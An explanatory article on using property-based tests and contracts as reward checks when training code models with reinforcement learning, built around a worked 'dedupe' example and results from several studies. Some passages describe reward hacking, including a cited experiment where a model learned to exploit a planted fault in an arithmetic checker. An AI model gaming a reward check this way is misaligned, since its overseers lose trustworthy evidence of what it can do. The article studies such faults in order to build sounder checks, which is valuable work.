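# Property-based and contract checks as reward signals for training code models

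## How code models learn from running programs, and what a property or contract adds

Reinforcement learning from execution trains a language model to write programs. The model attempts a programming task, a computer runs the result, and the training algorithm makes the attempts that ran correctly more likely in future. This suits programs better than most kinds of writing because a computer can find out what a program returns on a given input without anyone reading it. Someone must still decide what counts as correct and express that decision as a check, an executable procedure that accepts or rejects a program. The usual check is a handful of unit tests, each of which runs the program on one fixed input and compares the result with a known answer. Properties and contracts, two older ideas from software engineering, are alternatives. A property is a statement that must hold for every valid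 input, and a contract sets out what a function may assume and what it must guarantee.

Suppose the task is to write a Python function, `dedupe(xs)`, that removes repeated values from a list and keeps the first occurrence of each in its original order. It should turn [3, 1, 3, 2, 1] into [3, 1, 2].

### From a task to an update

The model receives the text of a task and samples several programs, called rollouts. The check runs each rollout and turns the outcome into a number, the reward. An update then changes the model's weights so that it is more likely to write programs like the better rollouts, and the cycle repeats with new tasks. Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, call the three phases rollout, evaluation and optimization.

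The evaluation phase can be simple. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reward function of about two dozen lines. The function writes the program and its tests into a temporary directory, runs them with pytest (a standard Python test runner), and returns 1 if every test passes, or 0 if any test fails or the run takes longer than three seconds. A real system also needs a hardened sandbox, because the program is untrusted.

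A reward of 1 or 0 does not yet settle how hard the update should push. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, settles it by comparing each rollout with the other rollouts on the same task. If the rewards in a group have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a rollout $i$ that earned the reward $r_i$ has the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

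The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to estimate the model's expected reward on each task. GRPO uses the group mean instead, which saves memory and computation. DeepSeek-AI (2025) used GRPO to train the reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1*, with 16 rollouts per question and 32 questions per step. GRPO's full objective also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises drift from a reference copy.

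With pass/fail rewards the formula gets simpler. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) works with $q$, the fraction of rollouts in the group that pass. A passing rollout then has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ and a failing one $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. If one program in sixteen passes, its advantage is about 3.9, while each of the fifteen failures gets about −0.26, so a rare success pulls hard on the model. This comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, gives extra weight to questions that nearly all or nearly none of the rollouts answer correctly. When all sixteen rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) does, to avoid dividing by zero.)

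The signal also doesn't show which line of a program is wrong. When there is one reward per program, *DeepSeekMath* assigns the same advantage to every token in it. A program with one wrong line is penalized as much as a program with nothing right in it.

Unit tests supplied rewards of this kind well before 2025. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey by Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), lists CodeRL (2022) and PPO-Coder (2023) as the early landmarks. CodeRL used graded penalties and a learned critic, and PPO-Coder added a bonus for structural similarity to a reference solution. RLEF (2024) then extended execution feedback to a model that revises its program over several turns.

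### What one unit test lets through

Suppose `dedupe` has a single unit test, which checks that the input [1, 1, 2] produces [1, 2], and the model samples four programs. Program A is correct. Program B always returns an empty list. Program C returns the distinct values in sorted order. Program D drops a value only when it repeats the value just before it.

The test rejects B. It accepts C and D because both return [1, 2], although C turns [2, 1] into [1, 2] and D leaves [1, 2, 1] unchanged. Each is a false acceptance, a wrong program that passes the check (many papers write "false positive"). The opposite error is a false rejection, or false negative, in which a correct program fails the check, perhaps because whoever wrote the test got the expected answer wrong.

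GRPO passes these errors on to the model. Programs A, C and D earn 1 and B earns 0, so the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43. A, C and D each get an advantage of +0.58, and B gets −1.73. The update therefore reinforces sorting the output as strongly as solving the task. A check that accepted only A would give A an advantage of +1.73 and the other three −0.58 each, so the wrong check changes the advantages of C and D from negative to positive. Training against a faulty check for long enough risks reward hacking, in which the model earns the reward without doing the intended task.

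A better unit test would fix this. The input [2, 1, 2] with the answer [2, 1] rejects both C and D. But someone has to think of that input and know its answer, and do the same for every task in a training set that may hold tens of thousands. The code data for *DeepSeek-R1* included 17,000 programming-contest questions and 8,000 bug fixes. For 7,655 problems from the contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder, which do not publish their tests, DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generate test inputs. It then discarded any test that known-correct submissions failed, which reduces false rejections, and selected from the rest tests that caught known-faulty submissions, which reduces false acceptances. Both steps depend on human solutions already marked right or wrong, which are hard to find outside programming contests.

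### Three properties that pin the function down

A property needs no known answers. For `dedupe`, three are enough:

- P1: no value appears twice in the output.
- P2: the input and the output contain the same set of values.
- P3: for any lists xs and ys, `dedupe(xs + ys)` begins with `dedupe(xs)`.

P1 and P2 come almost directly from the wording of the task. P3 covers order by requiring that values added at the end of a list do not change what the function has already kept from the start of it.

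| Program | Unit test [1, 1, 2] → [1, 2] | Property that rejects it | A smallest counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: returns an empty list | rejects | P2 | [0] gives [] |
| C: returns the sorted set | accepts | P3 | [1] gives [1], but [1, 0] gives [0, 1] |
| D: removes only adjacent repeats | accepts | P1 | [0, 1, 0] gives [0, 1, 0] |

Each wrong program breaks one property and satisfies the other two, so leaving out any of the three means accepting a wrong program. A property is stronger the more wrong behaviour it rules out. P1 alone is weak, since an empty list has no repeats and so passes. P1 and P2 together are much stronger but still accept C.

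Only `dedupe` satisfies all three properties on every input. To prove this, let f be any function that satisfies them, and use induction on the length of the list. For the empty list, P2 allows no values in the output, so f correctly returns an empty list. Now assume that f is correct on a list xs, and add one value v at the end. By P3, the output for the longer list is f(xs) followed by a possibly empty remainder. By P2, f(xs) already contains every value in xs, and P1 prevents those values from appearing again, so the remainder can contain only v. If v already occurs in xs, P1 forces the remainder to be empty. If v is new, P2 requires it to appear and P1 allows it only once, so the remainder is [v]. In both cases f returns what `dedupe` returns, which completes the induction.

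*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000), the paper behind the best-known tool for testing properties, also gives two laws that completely define list reversal. Reversing a one-element list leaves it unchanged, and reversing two joined lists gives the reverse of the second followed by the reverse of the first. List functions are an easy case, and most of what programmers write probably can't be defined so completely by so few laws.

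P1 and P2 each check a single run of the program, while P3 compares two runs, one on xs and one on xs + ys. This makes P3 a metamorphic relation, a property that links a program's outputs on two related inputs. Such relations are useful when the correct output is unknown. For example, nobody knows exactly which pages a search engine should return for a query, but adding a filter should not increase the number of results.

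### Trying a property on many inputs

The proof above assumes that the properties hold on every list, but a computer can try only some lists. A property-based test pairs a property with an input generator, which is code that produces inputs on which the property might fail. QuickCheck, which Claessen and Hughes wrote for Haskell, tries 100 random inputs by default and either reports success or prints a counterexample. When they deliberately misstated the law about reversing joined lists by putting the two halves in the wrong order, QuickCheck found a counterexample on the first attempt, with the lists [2] and [−2, 1].

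Passing a property test is weaker evidence when the generator produces mostly trivial inputs. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into an ordered list by generating random lists and discarding those that were out of order. The test passed in 100 cases, but only 19 of them had a list of more than one element, because short random lists are far more likely to be in order by chance. To avoid this, they used a generator that builds ordered lists directly.

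Hypothesis brought the method to Python. A Hypothesis test for `dedupe` fits in a few lines:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

small_lists = st.lists(st.integers(0, 5))

@given(small_lists, small_lists)
def test_dedupe(xs, ys):
    out = dedupe(xs)
    assert len(out) == len(set(out))            # P1
    assert set(out) == set(xs)                  # P2
    assert dedupe(xs + ys)[:len(out)] == out    # P3
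```

The first line after the import is the generator. It draws integers from 0 to 5 so that repeats are common. With a huge range, most lists would have no repeats, and program D handles those lists correctly. According to the Hypothesis documentation, the tool runs such a test on 100 inputs by default, not counting inputs that fail a stated condition.

When an input fails, Hypothesis looks for a simpler one that also fails, a process called shrinking. MacIver and Donaldson (2020), in *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation*, explain that the tool edits the sequence of random choices that produced the input, rather than the input itself, preferring shorter sequences and then smaller values. It runs each edited sequence back through the generator and keeps the result if the test still fails. Every shrunken input is therefore one the generator could have produced, so a generator that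 makes only valid inputs also yields valid counterexamples. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PBT-Bench*, illustrate this with a quicksort that loses any element equal to the pivot, the value it sorts around. Random lists with duplicates expose the fault, and a list as small as [0, 0] is enough.

Properties are attractive for testing software with many interacting parts mostly because of their coverage. Mason (2026), a software engineer who works on the database XTDB, reports in *XT26 Talks* relying on properties because XTDB's operations and data types combine in more ways than anyone could list by hand.

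### Contracts, checked at run time or proved

A contract attaches conditions to the function itself. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, compares it to an agreement with a courier. The customer pays and hands over a parcel of at most five kilograms, and the courier delivers it within four hours. In software, the customer's side is the precondition, which any call to the function must satisfy. The courier's side is the postcondition, which the function must make true by the time it returns. A class is a group of functions that share data, and a class invariant is a condition that applies to all of them.

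Meyer uses contracts to assign blame. A broken precondition is a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition is a bug in the function. If an input violates the precondition, the function does not have to satisfy its postcondition. Suppose a task specifies that `dedupe` receives a list of integers, but the generator supplies a list of lists. A correct program that uses a Python set will crash, because Python sets cannot hold lists. A reward check that counts this crash as a failure falsely rejects the program.

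For `dedupe`, the precondition is that xs is a list of integers, and P1 and P2 can go into the postcondition unchanged. P3 fits less well, since a postcondition normally describes one call and P3 compares two. The contract can instead require that values appear in the output in the order of their first positions in xs. Together with P1 and P2, that clause again determines the function.

A contract can be used to prove on paper that a program meets its conditions, or to check those conditions while the program runs. AdaCore's *Subprogram Contracts* traces the first use to the logic of Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare in the late 1960s. The second came with Meyer's language Eiffel in 1988. SPARK 2014, a language for high-reliability software, supports both with the same contract.

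A run-time check covers only the inputs that somebody tries. AdaCore's *Proof of Program Integrity* gives the example of a faulty absolute-value function that flips the sign of positive numbers and leaves negative ones unchanged. Its postcondition requires that the result not be negative, so the check raises an error when the function runs on 1, but a test that uses only 0 misses the bug. SPARK's proof tool, GNATprove, doesn't need test inputs because it translates the code and the contract into logical formulas, which automatic provers then try to show hold for all values.

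Proving that code meets its contract can require more than the code and the contract. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The function searches an array for a value and returns its position, or the array's length if the value is absent. Its three postconditions are that the result is within range, that the value is at the returned position unless that position is the array's length, and that the value does not occur earlier. The code is a plain loop, but a person or model must also write two loop invariants, statements that stay true on every pass through the loop, so that the verifier can connect the code with the postconditions.

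A correct program can still fail to be proved. AdaCore gives the example of a correct function for the greatest common divisor. Three automatic provers could not prove its postcondition, that the result divides both inputs, even with the time limit raised to a minute. Provers handle the arithmetic of division badly. Contracts therefore tend to let wrong programs through when they are checked at run time on too few inputs, and to reject correct programs when a prover has to verify them.

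A proof shows that a program meets its contract on every input, including untested ones, but it doesn't fix a weak contract. If P1 were the only postcondition of `dedupe`, a verifier could certify program B, which always returns an empty list, for all inputs.

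## Obtaining properties and contracts, and testing them before use

P1, P2 and P3 took some thought to find, even though `dedupe` is a very simple function. Writing properties by hand is too slow for a training set with tens of thousands of tasks, so today people mostly ask a language model to draft them. Some of the drafts are false and many are weak. A bad property distorts the reward of every rollout on its task, so it makes sense to test each draft before training starts.

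### Where properties come from

The easiest source of properties is a type annotation. From the signature `dedupe(xs: list[int]) -> list[int]`, a tool can infer that it should generate lists of integers as test inputs and that the output should also be a list of integers. This output property is very weak, since programs B, C and D all return lists of integers.

Properties and contracts can also come from code that people already trust. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Tests*, built PROBE, a tool that reads a function's own error checks. For example, `covariance` in Python's statistics module raises an error if its two lists differ in length or have fewer than two elements. From these checks, PROBE derives the rule that the generator should produce only pairs of lists of equal length, with at least two elements each.

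Documentation and the task text, the sources of P1 and P2, contain more information about what the function is for, but they can be misread. SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, has a function `compare(a, b, x)` whose documentation describes it as returning "<" if a < b. PROBE treated this as ordinary numerical order and produced a property requiring x² to come before x³. The function actually compares expressions by broad classes of growth rate and correctly puts x² and x³ in the same class, so the property rejected a correct program.

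A rollout can be checked directly by comparing its outputs with those of a reference solution. Tools can also infer conditions from recorded runs of a program. Daikon, an older tool described in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026), derives conditions that fit a fixed set of formula patterns. If the program has a bug, the inferred conditions can reflect it. Inferring properties from the rollout they are supposed to judge would therefore be a mistake, because a wrong program would meet the conditions derived from its own runs.

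A language model can read all of this material at once. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) tell their model to test only properties explicitly supported by the code's documentation, its comments or the way other code uses it, not the model's own assumptions.

### The main kinds, and what each lets through

| Kind | Example | A wrong program that passes |
|---|---|---|
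| Invariant | sorting a list keeps the same set of values | a sort that drops duplicates |
| Round trip | `decode(encode(x)) == x` | an encoder and decoder that both return their input unchanged |
| Metamorphic relation | sin(π − x) = sin(x) | a function that always returns 0 |
| Comparison with a slow reference | a fast sort agrees with a simple one on short lists | a sort that fails only on long lists |
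| Full postcondition | the maximum is in the list, and no element exceeds it | none |

The first three examples come from the prompt that Maaz and colleagues gave their model. Invariants are the easiest kind to write and usually the weakest, so they work best in groups.

Round-trip tests find real bugs. PROBE used one to discover that the array library Awkward changed some numbers when it wrote them to JSON and read them back. But a round trip tests two functions together, so errors in one can cancel errors in the other. The test is much stronger when the model writes only the encoder and an existing, trusted decoder reads the result.

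Metamorphic relations have the same weakness as invariants, and numerical ones must also allow for rounding. Python computes sin(π) as about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ rather than 0, so Python's own sine function fails a test of the sine relation at x = 0 if the test requires exact equality.

When a slow reference implementation exists, few other checks work better. It can be a few lines of brute-force code that are too slow for practical use. However, any mistakes in it carry over into the reward. Comparing outputs with it also rejects correct programs when a task has several right answers, such as two equally short routes between cities, unless the comparison accepts all of them.

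Prasetya and colleagues call a postcondition full if it accepts every correct output and rejects every wrong one. A partial postcondition also accepts every correct output but lets some wrong ones through. Their example is a function that finds the largest number in a list, and its contract fits in two short Python functions:

```python
def pre(a):
    return len(a) > 0

def post(result, a):
    return result in a and all(result >= x for x in a)
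```

Without the second half of `post`, a program that returns the smallest number passes. Full conditions are harder to write when "for all" and "there exists" aren't enough to express them. One task that Prasetya and colleagues discuss takes a string of properly nested brackets, so a precondition for it has to include a small recursive parser. A full postcondition can also duplicate the program. For example, "the output is whatever merge sort returns" defines sorting, but verifying that definition requires verifying merge sort first.

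Many of these patterns recur across libraries, and in a keynote talk Kim (2026) proposed collecting them as reusable skeletons for tests and proofs. A familiar pattern may still be useless for a particular function. Idempotence, for example, means that applying a function twice gives the same result as applying it once. It holds for `dedupe`, but also for B, C and D, so it would add nothing to the reward.

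### How well models write them

The studies below all prompt existing models without training them for this task. Most of the models date from 2025 or early 2026, so current ones probably do better.

Maaz and colleagues built an agent, running on Claude Opus 4.1, to find bugs in published Python packages. It reads a module and its documentation, proposes properties, writes them as Hypothesis tests and runs them. When a test fails, the agent decides whether the code or the test is at fault, and rewrites the test if necessary. On 933 modules from 100 packages, it produced 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56 each.

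Two of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 50 reports, drawn from the top 80% by an automatic score. They judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting to the maintainers. The reviewers often disagreed at first, with an agreement score of 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of the 21 reports with full marks on a later scoring scheme, 18 were valid and 17 worth reporting. One valid report concerned NumPy, whose random samples from the Wald distribution should never be negative but sometimes were, because of rounding. One false alarm concerned a class in the requests library. The class is built on Python's dictionary type, so the agent tested whether it behaved like a dictionary, but the maintainers had explained years earlier that it was not meant to.

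The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show that 44% of all properties written this way are false. Widely used packages have few bugs, so a failing test there is quite likely to be a bad test. Training rollouts are wrong much more often, so when the same property fails on one of them, the cause is more likely to be a bug in the program.

PBT-Bench, by Jing and colleagues, avoids the need for human judgement by planting 365 bugs across 100 problems built on 40 Python libraries. The model gets the faulty library and its documentation, and a test counts as finding a bug only if it fails on the faulty version and passes once the bug is removed. The planted bugs leave each library's existing tests passing, and ordinary random inputs almost never trigger them. Half the bugs need an input that meets several conditions at once, and another quarter appear only across several calls or runs.

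With a prompt that explained how to use Hypothesis, the eight models found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the bugs. With an open-ended prompt that did not mention properties, they found between 31.4% and 76.7%. The Hypothesis prompt raised the scores of three of the weaker models by more than 20 percentage points each. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by only 6.7 points, and it lowered DeepSeek V3.2's by 3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast's by 8.0. The models missed different bugs, so all but two of the 365 were reliably found by at least one model with at least one of the prompts. This is a good reason to pool properties from several models when building a training set. The scores are lower than they would be on ordinary bugs, because Jing and colleagues dropped or redesigned any problem on which both reference models found every bug.

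Contracts need a precondition as well as a postcondition, and Prasetya and colleagues tested both. They gave 24 models informal descriptions of 40 programs and asked for full conditions. The models could generally write them, and proprietary models did better than open ones, but no model got all 40 tasks right. Preconditions were easier than postconditions. Earlier work that they review suggests that writing a true condition is much easier than writing a complete one. One group asked small models for partial postconditions, such as a range that the result must fall in, and 99% were correct. Larger models that another group asked for full postconditions failed on about 39% of the programs, although a rule that each answer be a single assertion may have contributed to the failures.

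Leaving out the precondition causes a different problem, which *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) illustrates with a function that returns the largest prime factor of n. The task promises that n is greater than 1 and not prime. In an earlier study, a model wrote a postcondition requiring that the result divide n and have no divisor between 2 and its own square root. Outputs on the benchmark's test inputs all satisfied it. But CrossHair, a tool that searches for inputs that break a condition, reported a bug in the correct reference program at n = 1, because no precondition excluded that input.

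The same two-line postcondition is also weak. It never requires the *largest* prime factor, and a program that always returns 1 satisfies it for every n, because 1 divides everything and the range from 2 to 1 is empty, which leaves nothing to check. One missing clause therefore causes false rejections, and another causes false acceptances.

Richter and Wehrheim propose an alternative, NL2Contract, in which the model writes both preconditions and postconditions from the function's signature, documentation and surrounding code. They tested it with GPT-5, GPT-4o and CodeQwen 2.5. The contracts were generally sound for all possible inputs and could be used to distinguish buggy programs from correct ones. Verifiers raised fewer false alarms with these contracts than with postconditions alone.

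The strongest published result for contracts comes from Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs about them. *Verina* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 189 Lean tasks with hand-written contracts, and the best model at the time, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote acceptable contracts for 51.0% of them. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) reached 97.4% on the same benchmark with a system called LeetProof, but the two figures use different measures. Feng and colleagues used formal proof to compare each contract with the benchmark's own, then sorted the disagreements by hand. Of 188 contracts, 150 were logically equivalent to the benchmark's. In 16 other cases the benchmark's contract was faulty, and 5 contracts departed from the task's intended behavior.

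LeetProof uses a second model to review each contract that the first model drafts, then uses random testing to look for faults. The second model missed seven bad contracts, and testing caught two of them.

### Is the property true?

Known-correct programs must pass a property before it is used to assign reward. Suppose a model proposes that, for `dedupe`, reversing a list and then removing repeats gives the same result as removing repeats and then reversing. This holds for [1, 1, 2] and for every list without repeats, but it fails for [0, 1, 0]. Reversing that list changes nothing, so reversing first gives [0, 1], while removing repeats first gives [1, 0].

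Programs B and D satisfy the reversal rule on every list, while A and C break it. If the rule were the only check, GRPO would give B and D an advantage of +1 and A and C an advantage of −1, which would teach the model to avoid the correct answer.

Running A on random lists exposes the false rule quickly if the generator often repeats values, as the one in the Hypothesis test for `dedupe` does. It also helps to run several correct programs that work in different ways, because when a task has more than one right answer, a property can fit the reference solution and still reject other correct programs. Two of LeetProof's five bad contracts had this fault. They imposed conditions that the task did not ask for, such as a tie-breaking rule, so that only one output would count as correct.

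### Is it strong?

A true property can still be worthless, as idempotence was. To measure strength, one runs the property on mutants, which are deliberately wrong programs, and counts how many it rejects. The share rejected is the mutation score. Programs B, C and D can serve as the mutants for `dedupe`:

| Check | Correct program A | Mutants accepted | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal rule | rejects | B, D | 1 of 3 |
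| Idempotence | accepts | B, C, D | 0 of 3 |
| P1 | accepts | B, C | 1 of 3 |
| P2 | accepts | C, D | 1 of 3 |
| P3 | accepts | B, D | 1 of 3 |
| P1 and P2 | accepts | C | 2 of 3 |
| P1 and P3 | accepts | B | 2 of 3 |
| P2 and P3 | accepts | D | 2 of 3 |
| P1, P2 and P3 | accepts | none | 3 of 3 |

The reversal rule scores as well as P1 here, so the truth test has to come first. The score also depends on which mutants are in the set. If the set contained only B and D, P1 and P2 together would score 2 of 2, and nobody would notice that C passes both.

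Li and colleagues describe the two tests in terms of sets. Let $S$ be the set of correct behaviours, meaning pairs of an input and a correct output, and let $A_\varphi$ be the set of behaviours that a property $\varphi$ accepts. The property is true if $S \subseteq A_\varphi$, and it is stronger the less $A_\varphi$ contains beyond $S$. For several true properties used together,

$$S \subseteq A_{\varphi_1} \cap A_{\varphi_2} \cap \dots \cap A_{\varphi_n} \subseteq A_{\varphi_j} \quad \text{for every } j.$$

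Adding a true property to a check can only help, but adding a false one makes the check reject some correct behaviours. This risk grows with the number of properties. If each property independently has a 5% chance of being false, a check that combines ten of them has about a 40% chance of containing at least one false property, so a long list of untested properties is a bad basis for a reward.

One way to get mutants is to have a tool make small edits to a correct program, such as changing < to <=. Richter and Wehrheim instead had ChatGPT attempt each task and kept the attempts that behaved wrongly. These attempts are probably closer to the errors that appear in training.

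PROBE generates mutants that target specific properties. Once a property passes on the real function, a second model tries to write a wrong program that also satisfies it. If it succeeds, the first model gets the wrong program as feedback and must strengthen the property. On `dedupe`, the first model might start with P1. The second model writes a program that returns an empty list, so the first adds P2. The second then writes one that returns a sorted set, so the first adds P3. No wrong program satisfies all three properties, so the loop ends. On harder functions, where nobody can prove that the properties are complete, the loop ends when the second model fails to find another wrong program or after a fixed number of rounds.

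This method responds to the complaint that models write superficial tests, which run without error but barely constrain the function. Li and colleagues measured this on four Python packages, using a separate tool to make mutants, which are copies of the code with small edits. They scored only the 82 functions for which every system had written a test that the original code passed, and these functions had 695 mutants. Three doctoral students also read 20 tests from each of four systems to check validity.

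| System | Valid tests, of 20 | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted directly | 13 | 72.2% |
| GPT-5 with retrieved code from the repository | 14 | 73.1% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 70.8% |
| PROBE with Qwen3-80b | 19 | 78.0% |

Claude Code wrote no invalid tests in the sample, yet it had the lowest mutation score of the four. Li and colleagues suggest that it was playing safe, with properties that were true but too general to catch subtle faults. Twenty tests per system is a small sample, so the difference between 19 and 20 means nothing, but the difference between 13 and 20 is large. The wrong programs written to order account for much of PROBE's strength. Without them its mutation score fell by 7.5 to 11.6 points, depending on the underlying model. The full system still missed more than a fifth of the mutants. (Some small edits don't change what a program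 does, so 100% may be out of reach.)

### Testing contracts by changing the output

A contract can be tested without any wrong programs. A postcondition only looks at an input and an output, so it is enough to take a correct pair and alter the output. Feng and Sergey (2026), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, explain the method that LeetProof uses. Given an input $i$ with the intended output $o$, it makes three checks:

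- Admissibility: the precondition accepts $i$.
- Soundness: the postcondition accepts $i$ with $o$.
- Uniqueness: the postcondition rejects $i$ with every other output $o' \neq o$.

The first two make up the truth test, and the third is a strength test. Admissibility matters because if a precondition accepts no input, there is nothing to check and any program counts as correct.

Nobody can try every other output, so the tool looks for a counterexample. It samples some outputs at random and makes others by slightly changing the intended one. It flips a Boolean, adds a small amount to a number, or changes, inserts or deletes a list element. Small changes work better than random sampling because wrong outputs tend to look much like right ones.

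For the input [3, 1, 3, 2, 1], `dedupe` should return [3, 1, 2]. If P1 is the only postcondition, deleting an element from that output gives [3, 1], which P1 accepts, so the contract is too weak. If the postcondition is P1 and P2, changing, inserting or deleting one element always breaks at least one of them. These edits therefore reveal no problem, although the contract still accepts [1, 2, 3], which is in the wrong order. Finding that gap requires swapping two elements or getting a lucky random sample. The kinds of edit have to match the kinds of mistake that matter for the task.

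Feng and Sergey ran the three checks on human-written contracts published as reference answers in *Verina* and CLEVER, a similar Lean benchmark. The checks flagged 13 of 188 contracts in *Verina* and 18 of 104 in CLEVER, about 10% overall. The post describes all of these as too weak. The longer paper by Feng and colleagues classifies them in more detail and adds three faults in *Verina* that the random tests had not flagged, for a total of 34. Of these, 28 were contracts that were too weak, 5 were contracts that were wrong or possibly wrong in some other way, and 1 was a bug in a reference program. The maintainers of both benchmarks acknowledged the problems.

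One of the flagged contracts is for a function that finds the last position of a value in a sorted array and returns −1 if the value is absent. The postcondition has one clause for results of 0 or more and another for a result of exactly −1. Neither clause covers −2, so a program that always returns −2 satisfies the contract on every input, and a verifier would certify it. Requiring the result to lie between −1 and the last index fixes this.

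Another Lean contract checks the conversion of a number to binary with "db" added at each end, so 0 should become "db0db". The contract turns each character back into a digit by subtracting the character code of "0". Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers gives 0 when the result would be negative, so the contract treats "/", the character just before "0", as 0 and wrongly accepts "db/db". Testing with random strings would almost never reveal this fault, because so few begin and end with "db", but changing one character of the correct answer reveals it at once.

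An alternative to testing is to prove that a contract allows only the intended output for a given input. In Dafny, a verifier can often do this in milliseconds. Lean's automatic provers succeed less often, and a person or a costly model must write the remaining proofs. Feng and colleagues report that random testing found the 13 problems in *Verina* in 9 minutes, while comparing the contracts using AI-written proofs took about 8 hours. This difference probably determines which method people use when they have thousands of contracts to screen for a training set.

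The uniqueness check assumes that each input has one right answer, so it would wrongly flag a good contract for the partitioning step of quicksort, where the order within each part doesn't matter. Feng and Sergey suggest replacing uniqueness in such cases with a looser condition, for example that any two accepted outputs be equivalent under a user-defined relation.

All three checks also depend on the chosen examples. The other three bad contracts from LeetProof were too strict in edge cases. One of them applied the task's input limit to the output as well. The output in every example stayed within that limit, so the contract passed, but in training it would have rejected correct programs on inputs whose correct output exceeds the limit.

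## Generating inputs and turning test results into a reward

P1, P2 and P3 together can catch any wrong version of `dedupe`, but only if the test includes a list on which that version fails. Whoever sets up a training run has to choose the lists in advance, run every rollout on them in reasonable time, and turn the results into a numerical reward. A mistake at any of these steps can make a good set of properties ineffective.

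### How many inputs it takes to find a bug

Let q be the fraction of a generator's inputs on which a program breaks one of its properties. One random input misses the bug with probability 1 − q, and k independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance of finding the bug is therefore

$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

The value of q depends on the generator as much as on the bug. Program D, which drops a value only when it repeats the one just before it, fails when a value appears twice with something different in between. If the generator makes lists of ten numbers drawn uniformly from a million values, each pair of positions has a one-in-a-million chance of matching. Ten positions form 45 pairs, of which 36 are not neighbours, so q is about 0.000036 and 100 lists expose D only about 0.4% of the time. A 95% chance of catching it would take about 83,000 lists. If the values run from 0 to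 9 instead, a single list exposes D about 98% of the time, and 100 lists are almost certain to.

But small values can hide other bugs. Suppose a version of `dedupe` compares values with Python's `is`, which tests whether two values are the same object in memory, instead of `==`. Standard Python keeps one shared copy of each small integer, so this program handles lists of values from 0 to 9 correctly. It can fail once equal values are large enough for Python to store them separately. The generator that easily catches D has q = 0 for this bug, so generating more lists with it will not help. Values from 1,000 to 1,009 would expose both programs.

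The formula is only a guide for a tool like Hypothesis, which doesn't draw its inputs uniformly. In *Extracting Reliable Software from Unreliable Machines*, a talk about testing AI-written code, Keefer (2026) lists some of the tricks such tools use, including producing duplicate values on purpose and searching source code for constants to try. These tricks raise q for common bugs, but they raise it less for bugs like those planted in PBT-Bench, which need an input that meets several conditions at once.

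### Keeping the inputs valid

The precondition determines which inputs the generator may use. The generator can either make inputs freely and discard the invalid ones, or build only valid inputs.

Keefer's example is bin packing, the problem of fitting items into as few bins of a fixed size as possible. The test draws a bin size from 1 to 10 and then up to 15 items, none larger than the bin, and compares the program's packing with that of a reference program. If the generator instead drew 15 items from 1 to 10 regardless of the bin size, and discarded every case with an item that didn't fit, only about one case in eight would survive. Small bins would be almost untested, because 15 items nearly always include one too big for a small bin, and about 80% of the surviving cases would have a bin size of 10.

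Errors in the precondition cause errors in the reward. If the precondition is too loose, the check rejects correct programs, as with the contract for the largest prime factor. If it is too strict, bugs go unnoticed. For example, a version of `dedupe` that crashes on an empty list would pass if the generator never produced one.

### Seeds, time limits and cost

Random inputs make the reward noisy. If each input has a q = 0.01 chance of triggering a bug, a test of 100 inputs finds the bug 63% of the time. When every rollout gets its own random inputs, two identical copies of the buggy program will receive different rewards 46% of the time, and GRPO will then push the program's probability both up and down in the same update. All rollouts on a task should therefore be tested on the same inputs, using either a shared random seed or a saved file.

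In *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) have their model write ten inputs for each task before training and save them for reuse. The model writes the inputs one at a time, with an instruction to make each one structurally different from the earlier ones. Every rollout on a task then runs on the same saved inputs, along with the example inputs from the task text.

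If the inputs stay the same for the whole run, code with a bug that they miss will be rewarded at every step. Changing the seed between steps, while sharing it within each group, should help. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, describes an experiment that supports this. Researchers training a model on arithmetic planted a fault in the check, so that it accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". The model learned to exploit the fault, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, against 85.6% with a sound check. When a planted fault worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. A model is probably also less likely to learn to exploit a bug that passes under some seeds and fails under others, although it may still learn to exploit patterns in the inputs the generator produces.

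Every run also needs a time limit, since some programs never finish. Xu and colleagues treat a timeout like a crash, and the program gets no credit for that input. This is reasonable if the program caused the timeout, but a correct program can also time out because the machine is busy. Hypothesis has a separate deadline for each input, which Keefer's bin-packing test switches off. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) describe a larger version of this problem in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, where they trained a model to fix code that wouldn't compile. Failed containers and long compilation queues produced the same zero reward as a bad repair, so they sorted failures by cause and excluded those the model could learn nothing from.

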